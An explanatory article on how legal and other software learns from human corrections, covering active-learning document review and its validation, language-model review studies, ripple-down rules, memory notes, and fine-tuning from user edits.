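| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TREC 201 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 331 | 56 |
| TREC 202 | 11 | 12 | 12 | 29 | 26 |
| TREC 203 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 331 | 99 |
| TREC 207 | 11 | 23 | 13 | 50 | 35 |
| Matter A | 11 | 42 | 12 | 326 | 85 |
| Matter B | 8 | 10 | 10 | 41 | 20 |
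| Matter C | 4 | 8 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Matter D | 18 | 54 | 18 | 38 | 37 |

Continuous learning needed no more reading than the alternatives on any of the eight tasks. Training on 5,000 documents the model was unsure about took only slightly more reading than continuous learning on four tasks, but two to four times as much on the other four. With the best training size, it took only slightly more on all eight, but a lawyer cannot know that size in advance.

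This is because a lawyer in a lawsuit needs the documents, and a good classifier is only a means of finding them. Every relevant document she reads during continuous learning counts towards the result. Documents that are hard to classify may improve the classifier faster, but fewer of them are relevant.

Cormack and Grossman dispute some lawyers' argument that only random training examples could be free of bias. In their example, a collection holds a million emails and 100,000 spreadsheets, and 1% of each are relevant. A random sample of 1,100 documents would include about ten relevant emails but only about one relevant spreadsheet, with a 37% chance of no relevant spreadsheets at all. The classifier could then rank all spreadsheets low. Starting continuous learning with a random sample could also greatly increase the reading needed. On TREC 203, a random starting set of 1,000 documents contained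 only two relevant ones, and the number of documents that had to be read rose from 6,000 to 637,000.

These results come from simulations. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*, by O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, reports a test with ten barristers in a real Irish lawsuit over an insurance company's failure. They searched 169,000 documents for ten categories of material. They went through each category twice, some time apart, once with a free version of AutoTAR and once with a leading commercial tool. The free version used the logistic formula from the newsletter example and always showed the highest-scoring documents. The commercial tool filled 30% of its queue with other documents, some with middling scores and some picked at random, to broaden the classifier's training.

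O'Halloran and colleagues found that the free version had higher recall in all six categories they measured, though in one it led by only two points. Its recall ranged from 56% to 93%, compared with 24% to 69% for the other tool. Finding a relevant document with the free version cost 44% as much on average. These results favour a method developed by Cormack and Grossman, who co-wrote the paper. The case also settled before the barristers had finished four of the twenty reviews. And because the tools used both different classifiers and different mixes of documents, it is unclear from the test which of these caused the difference in results.

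### When to stop, and how to check the rest

The simplest stopping rule is to stop when the latest batches contain few relevant documents. The Irish barristers stopped after three consecutive batches of 200 in which fewer than 5% of the documents were relevant. A low yield shows that further reading would be expensive, but not how many relevant documents remain. Under this rule, the free version's recall was 93% in one category and 56% in another. The "knee method" instead plots the number of relevant documents found against the number reviewed. The curve usually climbs steeply, bends and flattens out, and the lawyer stops once it is much flatter after the bend than before.

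Neither rule resolves the legal question of whether the remaining documents are worth the cost of finding them. The answer depends on the case, so Ahmadia and colleagues reject a fixed target such as 75% or 80% recall. They advise the parties to agree before the review on what to measure and, where appropriate, when to stop.

After stopping, the producing party can check a random sample of the documents that nobody has read. Suppose that a collection holds 100,000 documents and the lawyers have read 12,000. They found 9,000 relevant and rejected 3,000, which leaves 88,000 unreviewed. They pick 2,000 of these at random and find 10 relevant ones, or 0.5%. If the same share of all 88,000 is relevant, the review missed about 440, and

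recall = 9,000 / (9,000 + 440) = 95%

Another sample might easily have contained six or fifteen relevant documents. The 95% confidence interval for the share is about 0.24% to 0.92%, or 210 to 810 missed documents. The interval for recall is therefore roughly 92% to 98%.

Practitioners call this check an elusion test because it estimates how many relevant documents eluded the review. The share of relevant documents in the sample is hard to interpret without knowing how many relevant documents the lawyers found. If they had found only 300 in the whole collection, the same 0.5% would mean a recall of 41%.

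The calculation also counts all relevant documents equally. Suppose the 88,000 include 20 messages that would decide the case, in which the supplier's managers discuss the late deliveries under a code name. The sample has a 63% chance of containing none of them, and if it contains one, that message counts no more than any other relevant document. To find a missed category like this, the lawyers have to search directly for particular people, dates, file types or names that come up in witness interviews.

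The sample also does not cover the 3,000 documents that the lawyers read and rejected. If they wrongly rejected 1,000 of them, recall is 86% rather than 95%.

Errors of this kind may partly explain the results in the Irish case. For one category, the barristers' own elusion test put the commercial tool's recall at 91%. An independent reviewer then judged samples of both reviewed and unreviewed documents without seeing the earlier decisions, and the estimate fell to 55%. The elusion test gave the higher estimate in five of the six categories with both figures. Reviewers who check their own work also know that the elusion sample is not supposed to contain anything relevant. In another category, one elusion sample gave a recall of 89% when the original barrister judged it and 15% when the independent reviewer did. O'Halloran and colleagues want lawyers to stop using elusion tests. A less drastic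 remedy is to sample the whole collection, including documents lawyers have already judged, and give the sample to someone who cannot see those judgments.

### What courts have accepted

A US court first approved the use of this kind of software in 2012, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. Judge Andrew Peck relied on the producing party's planned checks, including quality control of the software's results. He wrote that he might care less about the science inside the "black box" than about whether the software found the relevant documents with reasonably high recall and precision. In 2015, in *Rio Tinto v. Vale*, he called it "black letter law" that courts will allow a producing party to use such software if it wants to.

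A year later, in *Hyles v. New York City*, the requesting party asked Peck to make the city use the software instead of keyword searches. He thought the software would generally do better but refused, because the producing party is normally entitled to choose its own reasonable method. English courts have also encouraged use of the software, as a litigator at the law firm Hogan Lovells told the Law Gazette.

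Most later disputes concern what the producing party has to reveal. Requesting parties have asked to see the documents used to train the classifier, including irrelevant ones that they would otherwise never receive. In *Rio Tinto*, Peck observed that the seed documents matter much less in continuous active learning, and the AutoTAR tests support this.

Other disputes are about the final check. In a 2024 case over sexual assaults by Uber drivers, the company agreed to disclose its recall, but the parties disagreed about whether it also had to disclose the counts behind that figure, which show how wide the interval is. In a 2025 case about insulin prices, the parties disagreed about which documents the check should cover, the choice that accounted for the difference between 95% and 86% in the example above. In *Deal Genius v. O2Cool* (2023), running an extra search term over the discarded documents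 cast doubt on an elusion test. Courts have not settled on a single standard. In litigation over social media addiction, a judge ordered each side to take "reasonable steps" to validate its review but did not specify them.

### Review by language models

A language model can classify documents without any marked examples. Before a large review, senior lawyers write a protocol, from a few pages to dozens of pages long, that tells reviewers what counts as relevant. Omrani and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Bar*, gave GPT-4 such a protocol in a live case. Lawyers still correct the model by comparing its answers with their own on a test set and rewording the instructions until the answers agree closely enough. These corrections change the instructions but not the model's weights.

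In *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, Keeling, Mangum and colleagues tested aiR, Relativity's language-model product, on 1,600 documents from an old legal matter. Measured against the human reviewers' decisions, it had 89% recall and 85% precision. Its results were less consistent when sorting documents by legal issue.

The US law firm Redgrave compared aiR with Relativity's active learning tool in June 2026, using 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. A document was responsive, meaning it fell within the request, only if it related to compliance with federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. In one review, 24 contract lawyers worked through documents in the order set by the active learning tool. In the other, a lawyer wrote instructions for aiR. An expert judged a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing the results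 of either review and found 73 responsive. *Results Are In*, a summary on Relativity's website by Keeling, who co-wrote the study, reports 88% recall and 29% precision for aiR, against 64% recall and 39% precision for the contract lawyers and their tool. The aiR review took about 18 hours of lawyers' time, and the other took about 1,123.

Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, object that the two reviews did different jobs. For the active learning tool, a document counted as found only if a contract lawyer had also judged it responsive. For aiR, no lawyer had to agree. They recalculated recall, still against the expert's judgments, with the same rule for both:

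| Which documents count as found | Active learning tool | aiR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As Redgrave reported it | 64.4% | 87.7% |
| Only those that the contract lawyers also accepted | 64.4% | 59.5% |
| Everything the tool selected | 97.2% | 87.7% |

The last row makes the active learning tool look better than it was, because the tool had given the lawyers three quarters of the collection to read, and only about 9% of that was responsive by the expert's standard. But the row also explains the 64%, because the tool had ranked nearly all the responsive documents high enough for someone to read them, and the contract lawyers then rejected about a third of them. The lawyers also accepted many documents that the expert rejected, so they may have understood the request differently.

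The contract lawyers' own check did not reveal the problem. Cameron points out in *Gen AI TAR* that they took a standard sample of the documents they had set aside and got a recall of 100%. After reading aiR's explanations for 151 documents he had marked not responsive, the expert changed his mind on ten. Cameron notes that nobody tested whether similar explanations could have changed his mind about documents he had marked responsive, so the ten changes may reflect persuasion as well as correction.

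Cormack and Grossman also ran a variant of continuous active learning called S-CAL, in which lawyers mark a fixed number of documents and the classifier then decides the rest. Trained on 2,000 of the contract lawyers' decisions, S-CAL roughly matched aiR at both of aiR's usable settings. It also let the user choose any balance between recall and precision, and could exceed 90% recall if the user accepted more irrelevant documents. It ran in eight seconds on ordinary hardware, after less than an hour of preparation. Cormack and Grossman could not compare prices because Relativity declined to say what it charges for use beyond a subscription's allowance.

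aiR still leads on lawyers' time. At the contract lawyers' pace, marking 2,000 documents would take 50 to 65 hours, against 18 for aiR. At its stricter setting, aiR also agreed with the expert more closely than anything else in the comparison. The overlap was 0.42, compared with 0.36 for S-CAL and 0.32 for the contract lawyers. Cormack and Grossman list these figures but do not discuss aiR's lead, which could be due to chance with only 73 responsive documents in the sample.

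Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since Keeling's summary appeared on the vendor's website and Cormack and Grossman developed the rival method. The evidence also comes from one case, one team and one set of instructions, which Redgrave has kept confidential. The opioid litigation was widely reported, so the language model may have had an advantage it would not have in an obscure contract dispute.

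Courts have said little about this kind of review. Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026) found no authority that declared it reasonable to use generative AI to decide responsiveness. In England and Wales, the International Legal Technology Association published guidance on the practice for litigators in September 2025.

### Why mistakes cost little here

A classifier in document review serves a single case. If a lawyer wrongly rejects an email, the mistake can affect the ranking of similar emails in that case, but it has no effect on another client's case.

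Lawyers also read what the classifier selects. When it ranks an irrelevant document too high, a lawyer spends a minute reading it, and their decision becomes a new training example. Ranking a relevant document too low is more serious because the document can be missed, but lawyers can estimate from a sample how many such documents there are.

In continuous active learning, the program trains a new classifier for each batch, using all the lawyers' decisions so far, and discards the old one. If a lawyer changes her mind about a document, she changes its label, and the first decision has no effect on the next classifier. Lawyers can also relabel the affected documents when their understanding of the case changes.

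These protections depend on how the lawyers use the tool. If they produce all the documents it selects without reading them, nobody catches the irrelevant or privileged ones. If a firm reuses the classifier in its next case, decisions made under one request will influence the ranking under another, where the same kind of document may matter for a different reason or not at all.

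## Keeping corrections as written notes and rules

Lawyers can discard a document-review classifier when the case ends, but they expect a drafting tool to apply their corrections to later contracts. A tool can do this without changing its model by storing each correction as a written rule that a program follows or a note that the model reads. Hospital pathologists have worked with such rules since the early 1990s.

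### Ripple-down rules

When a pathology laboratory returns a patient's test results, it may add a comment interpreting them. A program can produce these comments from rules, but such programs used to be hard to maintain because a new rule that corrected one report could introduce errors in others. Ripple-down rules reduce this problem by making each new rule an exception to the rule that gave the wrong comment, and by storing the case that prompted the correction.

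Suppose the program has the rule "if TSH is high, comment that the thyroid may be underactive". (TSH is the hormone that stimulates the thyroid.) A pathologist wrote the rule for a woman of 60 who took no medicine, and the program stored her results. The same comment now appears on the report of a man of 45 who already takes thyroid hormone. His doctor knows about his thyroid, and a more useful comment would be that the dose may be too low. The correction takes five steps:

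1. The pathologist rejects the comment and chooses the right one.
2. The program finds the rule behind the wrong comment and shows her the stored case, with a list of the ways in which the two patients differ: sex, age and medication.
3. She picks the difference that matters, which is medication.
4. The program adds an exception to the rule: "if the patient takes thyroid hormone, comment instead that the dose may be too low".
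5. It stores the man's case with the exception, for use in later corrections.

The program considers the exception only after a case has satisfied the original rule, so the change cannot affect reports on kidney function. The woman's comment stays the same because the program rejects any exception that would alter the result for a stored case. Compton, Preston and colleagues caution in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* that this check is not total validation, since it protects only the stored cases. If the pathologist had picked "under 50" instead of the medication, the program would have accepted that too, and an untreated 45-year-old would later get the wrong comment.

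Someone would then have to notice the mistake and add a further exception. Suryanto, Richards and Compton (1999) say in *The automatic compression of multiple classification ripple down rule knowledge based systems* that maintenance is manageable because experts never modify or delete a rule, and only add to it.

The first large system of this kind was PEIRS, which wrote comments on laboratory reports at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. A staff pathologist with no programming skills maintained it as part of his routine duties, and PEIRS gained over 950 rules during nine months of operation. According to *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an appendix to a book on the method, PEIRS began routine use with about 200 rules and ended with about 2,000. The laboratory issued about 500 reports a day, about 100 of them with comments, and a pathologist checked the comments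 PEIRS produced. The hospital stopped using PEIRS because its new information system could not send PEIRS cases or receive its comments.

In the original design, each case led to one conclusion, so a report that needed several comments could require the same correction in several places. A later design allows many conclusions per case. A new rule can then affect cases anywhere in the system, so the expert has to add conditions until no stored case satisfies the rule by mistake. Compton and colleagues were surprised that experts usually had a precise enough rule after looking at only two or three stored cases.

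Members of the PEIRS group later founded a company, Pacific Knowledge Systems, whose largest rule set has about 16,000 rules. *Industrial Applications* also describes a set of 3,000 rules that grew over eight years. Pathologists spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about 10 hours or fewer in each later year, or roughly two minutes a rule. (Paul Compton, who helped develop the method, owns a small share of the company.) Beamtree (2023), which sells the software as RippleDown, says that 85.4% of 7.5 million reports from 12 laboratories in 2011 passed without a manual check. That figure shows how much the laboratories trusted the rules, not how often the comments were right.

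A system that learns only from rejected comments can't learn from the 85% that nobody reads. Compton and colleagues therefore tried having the program flag unusual cases. For each chain of rules, the program records the values it has seen, such as the range of ages, and issues a warning when a new case falls outside them. In a first test, they rebuilt 600 rules of a medical system by hand. Every error triggered a warning, but about 40% of cases triggered a false one. In larger tests with a simulated expert, the warnings caught many errors but not all. The program checks each feature separately, so if a chain of rules has already handled children with low readings and adults with high ones, a child with a high reading triggers no warning.

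### From rules to notes

Ripple-down rules need information in named fields. A program can check whether TSH is above a threshold, but a contract has no field showing whether a sentence imposes a duty on a consumer. A language model can classify the sentence from its text, so a memory note can state its condition in ordinary words. But this loses the guarantee about stored cases, because the model may interpret a note differently from one draft to the next, and adding a note can change results that were already right.

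A memory system first has to detect that the user has corrected something, then write a note. Detection is easy when she types "remember that I never use Latin" and harder when she silently deletes a phrase. Spark, a memory system that Tablan and colleagues built and tested, gives each note a title, its content and a search question, phrased as a future user of the note might ask it. A lawyer's note might have the question "How does this client want duties worded in consumer contracts?" Spark compares this question with the model's searches during later tasks, so a note with a badly chosen question may never be retrieved.

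Once the system has retrieved a note, the model has to decide whether it fits the task and then follow it. A person or the software must also revise or delete notes that turn out to be wrong. In Spark, the model can extend a note and rate whether it helped, and these ratings affect the note's rank in later searches. The system also merges notes that repeat one another, removes ones that have decayed, reconciles conflicts, and derives new notes from clusters of related ones. No person had to approve any of this in the experiments. A law firm should be especially wary of the derived notes, because no lawyer gave the instructions they contain.

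Condensing notes can also remove important information. Tablan and colleagues cite work by Zahn and Chana in which compressing a model's in-context memory lost 60% of its facts and silently dropped constraints on the model's behaviour. If a note reads "use the short form, except for regulated clients" and the exception is lost, the model might wrongly use the short form for those clients.

### What a frozen model can learn from its notes

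Tablan and colleagues tested Spark on 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank, taken from the public benchmark τ-bench. In each task, a language model talks to a customer played by another model and uses tools to change a database. The attempt succeeds only if the database ends up in the correct state. The model can search about 700 policy documents, but it has to work out which rules apply. Even when the benchmark's designers put the right documents into the instructions, the best models solved only about 40% of the tasks.

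Two models, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5, attempted every task four times. With memory on, the store began empty and the model wrote one note after each attempt, in the form "when this happens, then do that". Under the first kind of feedback, the model learned only whether the attempt had succeeded, so after a failure it could record what to avoid but not what would have been right. Under the second kind, it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure, much as a lawyer might send back a corrected draft. The system blocked notes during the conversation so that the model could not store a confident mistake before learning the result.

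In a further experiment, each model read the finished notes that the other had written from corrections.

| Model and notes | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Large, no memory | 6.4% | 13 |
| Mistral Large, told only success or failure | 10.3% | 16 |
| Mistral Large, given corrections | 17.0% | 32 |
| Mistral Large, reading Sonnet's notes | 28.9% | 51 |
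| Claude Sonnet 5, no memory | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, given corrections | 39.7% | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, reading Mistral's notes | 31.4% | 46 |

The percentages for a model's own notes include the first attempt, when it had no notes on the task yet. With corrections, Mistral solved 9 tasks on the first attempt and 23 on the fourth, while Sonnet went from 26 to 48. Without memory, neither model improved. The corrections mattered most on the 84 tasks that Mistral never solved unaided. It solved 22 of these at least once with corrections, and 5 when the only feedback was whether it had succeeded.

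Despite these large gains, Mistral still failed 74 of the 97 tasks on its fourth attempt, when it had already received the correct actions for every task it had failed before. After solving a task with the help of corrections, it solved the same task on the next attempt only 65% of the time. The figure was 88% with notes it wrote knowing only whether it had succeeded or failed, possibly because those notes recorded approaches it had already found and carried out itself. This comparison rests on few tasks, and the true gap could be anywhere from 2 to 47 percentage points. A lawyer who sees her correction in the tool's list of notes therefore cannot assume that the next draft will follow it.

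The model attempted each task four times, so it may simply have stored the answers. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer's words varied between attempts, that each note applied only if the model recognised the situation, and that the notes also helped a different model. The benefit to the other model is weaker evidence than it seems, because that model attempted the same tasks. In their own data, little seems to have carried over from one task to another. The models attempted all 97 tasks once before repeating any, so during the later tasks the store held notes from most of the earlier ones. Yet models with memory did about as well on first attempts as models without it. Tablan and colleagues think this is because each task had its own decisive rule. The experiment supports using notes for requests that recur, such as a client's standard contract, but provides little evidence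 on whether a note from one kind of work improves another.

The notes did not clearly hurt Mistral's performance on tasks it could already do. Of the 13 tasks it solved without memory, it solved 10 with corrections, a drop that could be due to chance. But the feedback was always right, each condition was run only once, and the company that ran the experiment sells the product.

### Two designs for lawyers

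Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms and corporate legal departments, announced its memory feature in August 2026. *Memory is Here* (2026) describes notes that work as standing instructions, such as to keep emails to a certain client's general counsel under 150 words. The tool saves a note when a lawyer asks it to, or when she types something that signals a preference, such as wanting all summaries to begin with the main point. In both cases, a card shows her what it saved. She can search, edit and delete her notes on one settings page, or turn memory off. When a note shapes an answer, the tool cites it as it would a source. Harvey says it never uses individual memories to train AI models.

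Both triggers Harvey describes are things a lawyer types to the tool, so changing a word in the draft activates neither. The tool therefore avoids many of the false lessons that come from guessing the reason for an edit, but the lawyer has to put her preference into words. The citations help her notice when the tool has applied a note in the wrong place, but not when it has failed to retrieve a note it should have applied.

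Each lawyer's notes apply only to her own work, across the web application, Outlook and Word. In January, Harvey (2026) had invited customers to help design a broader memory that could also hold details of a matter (a piece of work for a client), relevant precedents and approved best practices. In August, it was still building memory tied to a matter or project, and planned to add memory for whole organisations after that. The August version was in early access, and Harvey expected to make it generally available within a couple of weeks.

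Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, has proposed a more ambitious design for its assistant, CoCounsel. Misra and Kapoor, in *Why legal agentic memory systems need a fiduciary standard*, divide memory into preferences and methods. A lawyer can suggest preferences, but the firm's knowledge managers, who look after its templates and know-how, must approve each one before it is applied more widely. When instructions conflict, the assistant follows the higher-ranked source, such as senior counsel over a passing remark or a reviewed final version over an early draft.

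Methods would come from records of how lawyers did a piece of work and what happened next, such as whether a clause survived to signing or a reviewer reversed it. These outcomes can have many causes. For example, the other side may have accepted a clause because it favoured them. Once a method has worked well across enough matters, a knowledge manager could approve it as a plain-text file that lawyers can read. The file would have version numbers so that the firm knows which version each matter used.

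Misra and Kapoor also argue that legal memory has to be connected to a provider's own legal database, so that notes relying on an overruled case can be found. Thomson Reuters owns such a database and many of its competitors don't, so the argument also promotes the company's product. But the need is real, because a note doesn't update when the law changes. Much of the design was unsettled when they wrote. They were still building the evaluation and asked readers how widely a firm should share methods and whether a knowledge manager or a partner should sign off on them.

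### One edit, three possible notes

Suppose a lawyer is using a drafting tool to write a contract between her client Northgate, a furniture seller, and its customers. The tool writes "the customer shall pay within 14 days", and she changes "shall" to "must". She may have done this because Northgate wants plain English, because she thinks all consumer contracts should use it, or because she dislikes the word "shall". Each reason calls for a different note, even though the edit is the same. In this example, the first reason is the true one, and Northgate wants plain English only in what its customers read.

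| Note | Northgate's next consumer contract | Northgate's contract with a timber supplier | Another client's loan agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Too broad: "Use 'must' instead of 'shall'." | Changes it | Changes it wrongly | Changes it wrongly |
| Too narrow: "In clause 7 of Northgate's March contract, write 'must pay'." | Leaves it wrongly | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| Right: "In Northgate's consumer contracts, use 'must' instead of 'shall' for duties." | Changes it | Leaves it | Leaves it |

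A note to replace "shall" with "must" should apply only to duties, because "shall" has other uses. In the clause "this agreement shall end on 31 December", for example, "must" would turn an end date into an obligation to end the agreement. The note should also exempt quotations and legally required wording.

The method behind ripple-down rules can help the system choose between the three. The system can look for earlier documents in which the lawyer left "shall" alone and ask her what distinguishes them from this one. For the timber contract, she can answer that a business is on the other side, and for another client's consumer contract, that only Northgate has asked for plain English. Asking her is better than treating the earlier documents as proof, because she may have left "shall" in them without noticing. The system can store the documents she confirms as cases and check later versions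 of the note against them.

If a firm records the client and contract type for each document, ordinary code can check those two conditions before the model sees the note. The model then has to judge only whether a sentence imposes a duty. If notes apply to all of a lawyer's work, as in Harvey's August design, the note's wording has to limit it to Northgate, and the model has to get all three conditions right. Misra and Kapoor propose computing the limits from a matter's records whenever the system writes or reads a note, mainly to keep one client's information out of another's work.

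### When two partners disagree

Suppose a second partner who works for Northgate changes "must" back to "shall". If both preferences are personal, each partner gets the drafts they prefer until they work on the same contract. Half of that contract may then use "must" and the other half "shall", and a reader could reasonably assume the difference is deliberate. If the partners share a store of notes and the latest edit overrides earlier ones, the wording depends on who opened the document last.

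The system should first check whether the two partners really disagree. The second partner may have been working on Northgate's credit agreements, where a lender insists on its own text. In that case both are right, and the note needs an exception for credit agreements.

If they do disagree, ranking the sources settles some conflicts. A sensible order is the law, the client's instructions, the lawyer responsible for the matter, the firm's house style and then personal taste. If Northgate has asked for plain English, its request outranks both partners' preferences. When the client has no view and the partners have equal standing, ranking by seniority, as Misra and Kapoor suggest, doesn't resolve the conflict, and the system has to ask whoever is responsible for the matter.

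Until that person decides, the first note should stay as it was, with the objection beside it. Tablan and colleagues used a similar safeguard in their experiment. The model could not contradict or weaken a note that came from a verified correction. If its experience seemed to conflict with one, it had to save a separate note describing the conflict. It could merge two such notes when nearly identical situations called for different actions. Without such a safeguard, a model reconciling the two partners' views might write "use 'must' or 'shall' as appropriate", which would help nobody.

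### When the law changes

Suppose next that Northgate starts selling in another country, where the law requires its consumer contracts to include a cancellation notice with prescribed text that contains the word "shall". The note still matches, because this is a consumer contract for Northgate. The model may change the word and make the notice invalid, unless the note exempts prescribed wording and the model recognises it as such.

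In another version of the example, the lawyer made the original edit because a statute required plain language, and the legislature later replaces that statute with one that sets out approved terms. If Northgate simply likes plain English, the note remains a valid preference wherever the new law leaves room for it, but if the old statute was the only reason for the note, it no longer has a basis. The note therefore needs to record the reason, along with who gave the instruction, when, and in which document, because a later lawyer who reads only "use 'must'" can't tell whether it still applies.

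If each note linked to the statute it relies on, the system could find every affected note when the law changes. Misra and Kapoor envision this for overruled cases. But many notes don't rest on a legal source, and a client can change its mind without any database recording it. Those notes need an owner and a review date.

An outdated note is often worth keeping, because contracts made before a change in the law may still be subject to the old law. Misra and Kapoor describe memory systems that record when each fact held and mark outdated facts as no longer valid instead of deleting them. A firm can then apply the old note when it amends an old contract and the new note when it drafts a new one.

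Withdrawing the note also doesn't change the contracts already drafted under it, which all still contain "must". If a lawyer starts the next draft from one of them, the model will probably copy the wording. The firm therefore has to be able to find the documents that the note affected and correct its templates as well as its stored notes.

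## Changing the model itself from edits and acceptances

A note helps only if the system retrieves it and the model follows it. Fine-tuning instead changes the model's weights, so a correction can affect later drafts without being retrieved. The developer first has to turn each correction into training data, and a single edited draft can supply three kinds.

### One edit, three training objectives

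Suppose the drafting tool again writes "the customer shall pay within 14 days" in Northgate's contract, and the lawyer changes "shall" to "must". Call the request and its documents x, the tool's draft y and the lawyer's version y′. A language model assigns a probability to every possible text. Write π(y | x) for the draft's probability under the model in training, and π₀(y | x) for its probability before training. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) analyses three ways to use the edit.

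Imitation treats the lawyer's version as an example to copy:

maximise the average of log π(y′ | x)

Training on an expert's edited version makes the model more likely to produce that version. The training doesn't use the tool's original draft, so the model gets the same example whether the expert changed one word or rewrote the page.

Preference training uses both versions, as a preferred and a rejected text. The usual method, direct preference optimisation, compares how far training has changed the probability of each:

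maximise the average of log σ(β log [π(y′ | x) / π₀(y′ | x)] − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)])

Here σ is the logistic function from the newsletter example, and β is a constant that controls how close the model stays to its starting point. Before training, both ratios are 1, so both logarithms are 0 and σ gives 0.5. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the lawyer's version and halves that of the draft, σ gives 0.8. The formula compares only the two changes, so the result also improves when both texts become less likely, as long as the draft's probability falls by a larger factor.

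The third method measures how much the lawyer changed and treats that as a cost. A program counts the words she inserted, deleted or replaced and divides by the length of the draft. She replaced one word of seven, so the cost is 0.14. A second model, f, learns to predict this cost by minimising the squared difference between its predictions and the measured costs. The drafting model then writes new drafts, and training tries to

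minimise the average of f(x, y) + β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

The first term lowers the expected amount of editing, and the second penalises moving away from the original model. The reward is the cost with its sign reversed. Counting words is crude because changing "14 days" to "40 days" also has a cost of 0.14 but matters much more to the customer.

In Misra and colleagues' analysis, imitation works best when users often turn a draft into the ideal text. If a lawyer does this at least 30% of the time, whatever the draft, her edited drafts as a group are at most 70% as far from the ideal as the tool's drafts. A model trained to imitate them will still have this remaining distance from the ideal, even with more edits of the same kind. Preference training needs only edits that improve the draft, but the pairs must cover the kinds of text the model might write later. The cost method needs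 the fewest examples when the amount of editing follows a simple pattern and the original model already writes good drafts fairly often.

Misra and colleagues then trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to write summaries and emails. Another language model simulated the users, whose hidden preferences depended on the type of source text. "Thorough" users edited a draft to meet all their preferences, while "partial" users acted on a few at a time. The table shows the average edit cost over 200 new requests, all from thorough users. The columns show which users supplied the training edits.

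| Training method | Summaries, thorough | Summaries, partial | Emails, thorough | Emails, partial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both objectives added together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the three trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, imitation improved summaries much more when the edits were thorough. Preference training did better than imitation with partial edits, but with thorough edits it produced worse summaries than no training. Training on the sum of the two objectives gave by far the best summaries, but it barely improved the emails when users made only partial edits.

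The method in the last row trains all three models and uses a program to choose one for each new request. The program favours the model whose drafts have needed the least editing so far, with a bonus for models it has rarely tried. In these averages, the method is never more than 0.08 behind the best one, compared with 0.15 for the added objectives and 0.87 for preference training. On Misra and colleagues' own worst-case measure, the two combinations tie at 0.16. They did not test the cost method because it is hard to implement. No human did any of the editing. The models that used preference training tended to repeat text until they hit the length limit, so Misra and colleagues used a program to trim the repeats before scoring.

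### Limiting a change to the work it fits

None of these objectives restricts a lesson to the cases where it should apply. A model trained on the Northgate edit may start writing "must" in another client's loan agreement. Li and colleagues try to prevent this with a system called SLIFT. Before training, SLIFT uses the frozen model to separate a user's message into single points and checks whether every fully correct answer to the original request would have to satisfy each one.

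Suppose the lawyer replies, "The term sheet says 30 days, this client prefers 'must', and please draft a covering email." Any correct contract needs the 30 days, so SLIFT labels that point a Fix, the only kind that should change the model's default behaviour. The preference for "must" is compatible with the request but optional, so it is a Spec. The covering email is a new task, which SLIFT labels Null and does not learn from. In logs of real conversations, the smaller of the two models tested labelled 19% of points Fix, 43% Spec and 38% Null.

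The system trains two adapters. For the first, the frozen model processes the logged answer again with the Fix in its input and computes new probabilities for each next word. The adapter learns to match these probabilities without the Fix in its input, and an extra term in the objective keeps it close to the model's original behaviour. The second adapter learns from the Specs. It takes a request and the first adapter's answer, then outputs either "keep", or "apply" with an instruction for one round of revision.

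On a benchmark with simulated feedback, SLIFT raised the average score from 49.2 to 55.9 with Qwen3-8B and from 49.8 to 53.2 with Ministral3-14B. Ordinary imitation and preference training on the same logs left both models slightly below their starting scores. With the larger model, sending Fixes and Specs through one adapter lowered the score by about two points. Training the second adapter without any "keep" examples lowered the score on a separate test of following explicit instructions from 69.7% to 57.6%. Li and colleagues think the adapter then revised answers that already met the instructions.

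Real feedback helped less. On requests like those in the real logs, the larger model's answers beat the logged ones only about one percentage point more often after training than before. Li and colleagues judged the feedback fully usable in 97% of the simulated tasks but only 50% of the real ones. The second adapter also has to use the request and the answer to determine whether a refinement applies. If neither identifies Northgate, the adapter has no way to determine whose preference applies, and nobody can inspect it to read the condition it has learned.

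### Cursor's loop

Cursor trains on acceptances and complaints at a scale that no law firm can match. Its Tab feature suggests a programmer's next change as she types, and she presses the Tab key to accept it. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. If 500 lawyers each asked for 20 drafts a day, they would need about 110 years to make as many requests as Tab handles in one day.

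A suggestion that the programmer doesn't want interrupts her, so the model has to learn when to show nothing. Suppose Cursor wants a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance, p, is above 25%. It can give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. The expected reward for a suggestion is then

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward is 0.15 at p = 40%, so the model should make the suggestion, and −0.15 at p = 10%, so it should stay silent. The same method works for any threshold t, with a reward of 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection. For example, a legal drafting tool that should interrupt only when it is at least 80% likely to be right would earn 0.2 for an acceptance and lose 0.8 for a rejection. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and also accounts for the size of a suggestion.

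Cursor could have left the model alone and filtered its output. Jain cites a 2022 analysis which found that a rival, GitHub Copilot, used a small logistic model with 11 features and hid suggestions that scored below 15%. Cursor chose to change the model's weights, using the policy gradient:

direction of the update = average of (reward × gradient of log π(a | s))

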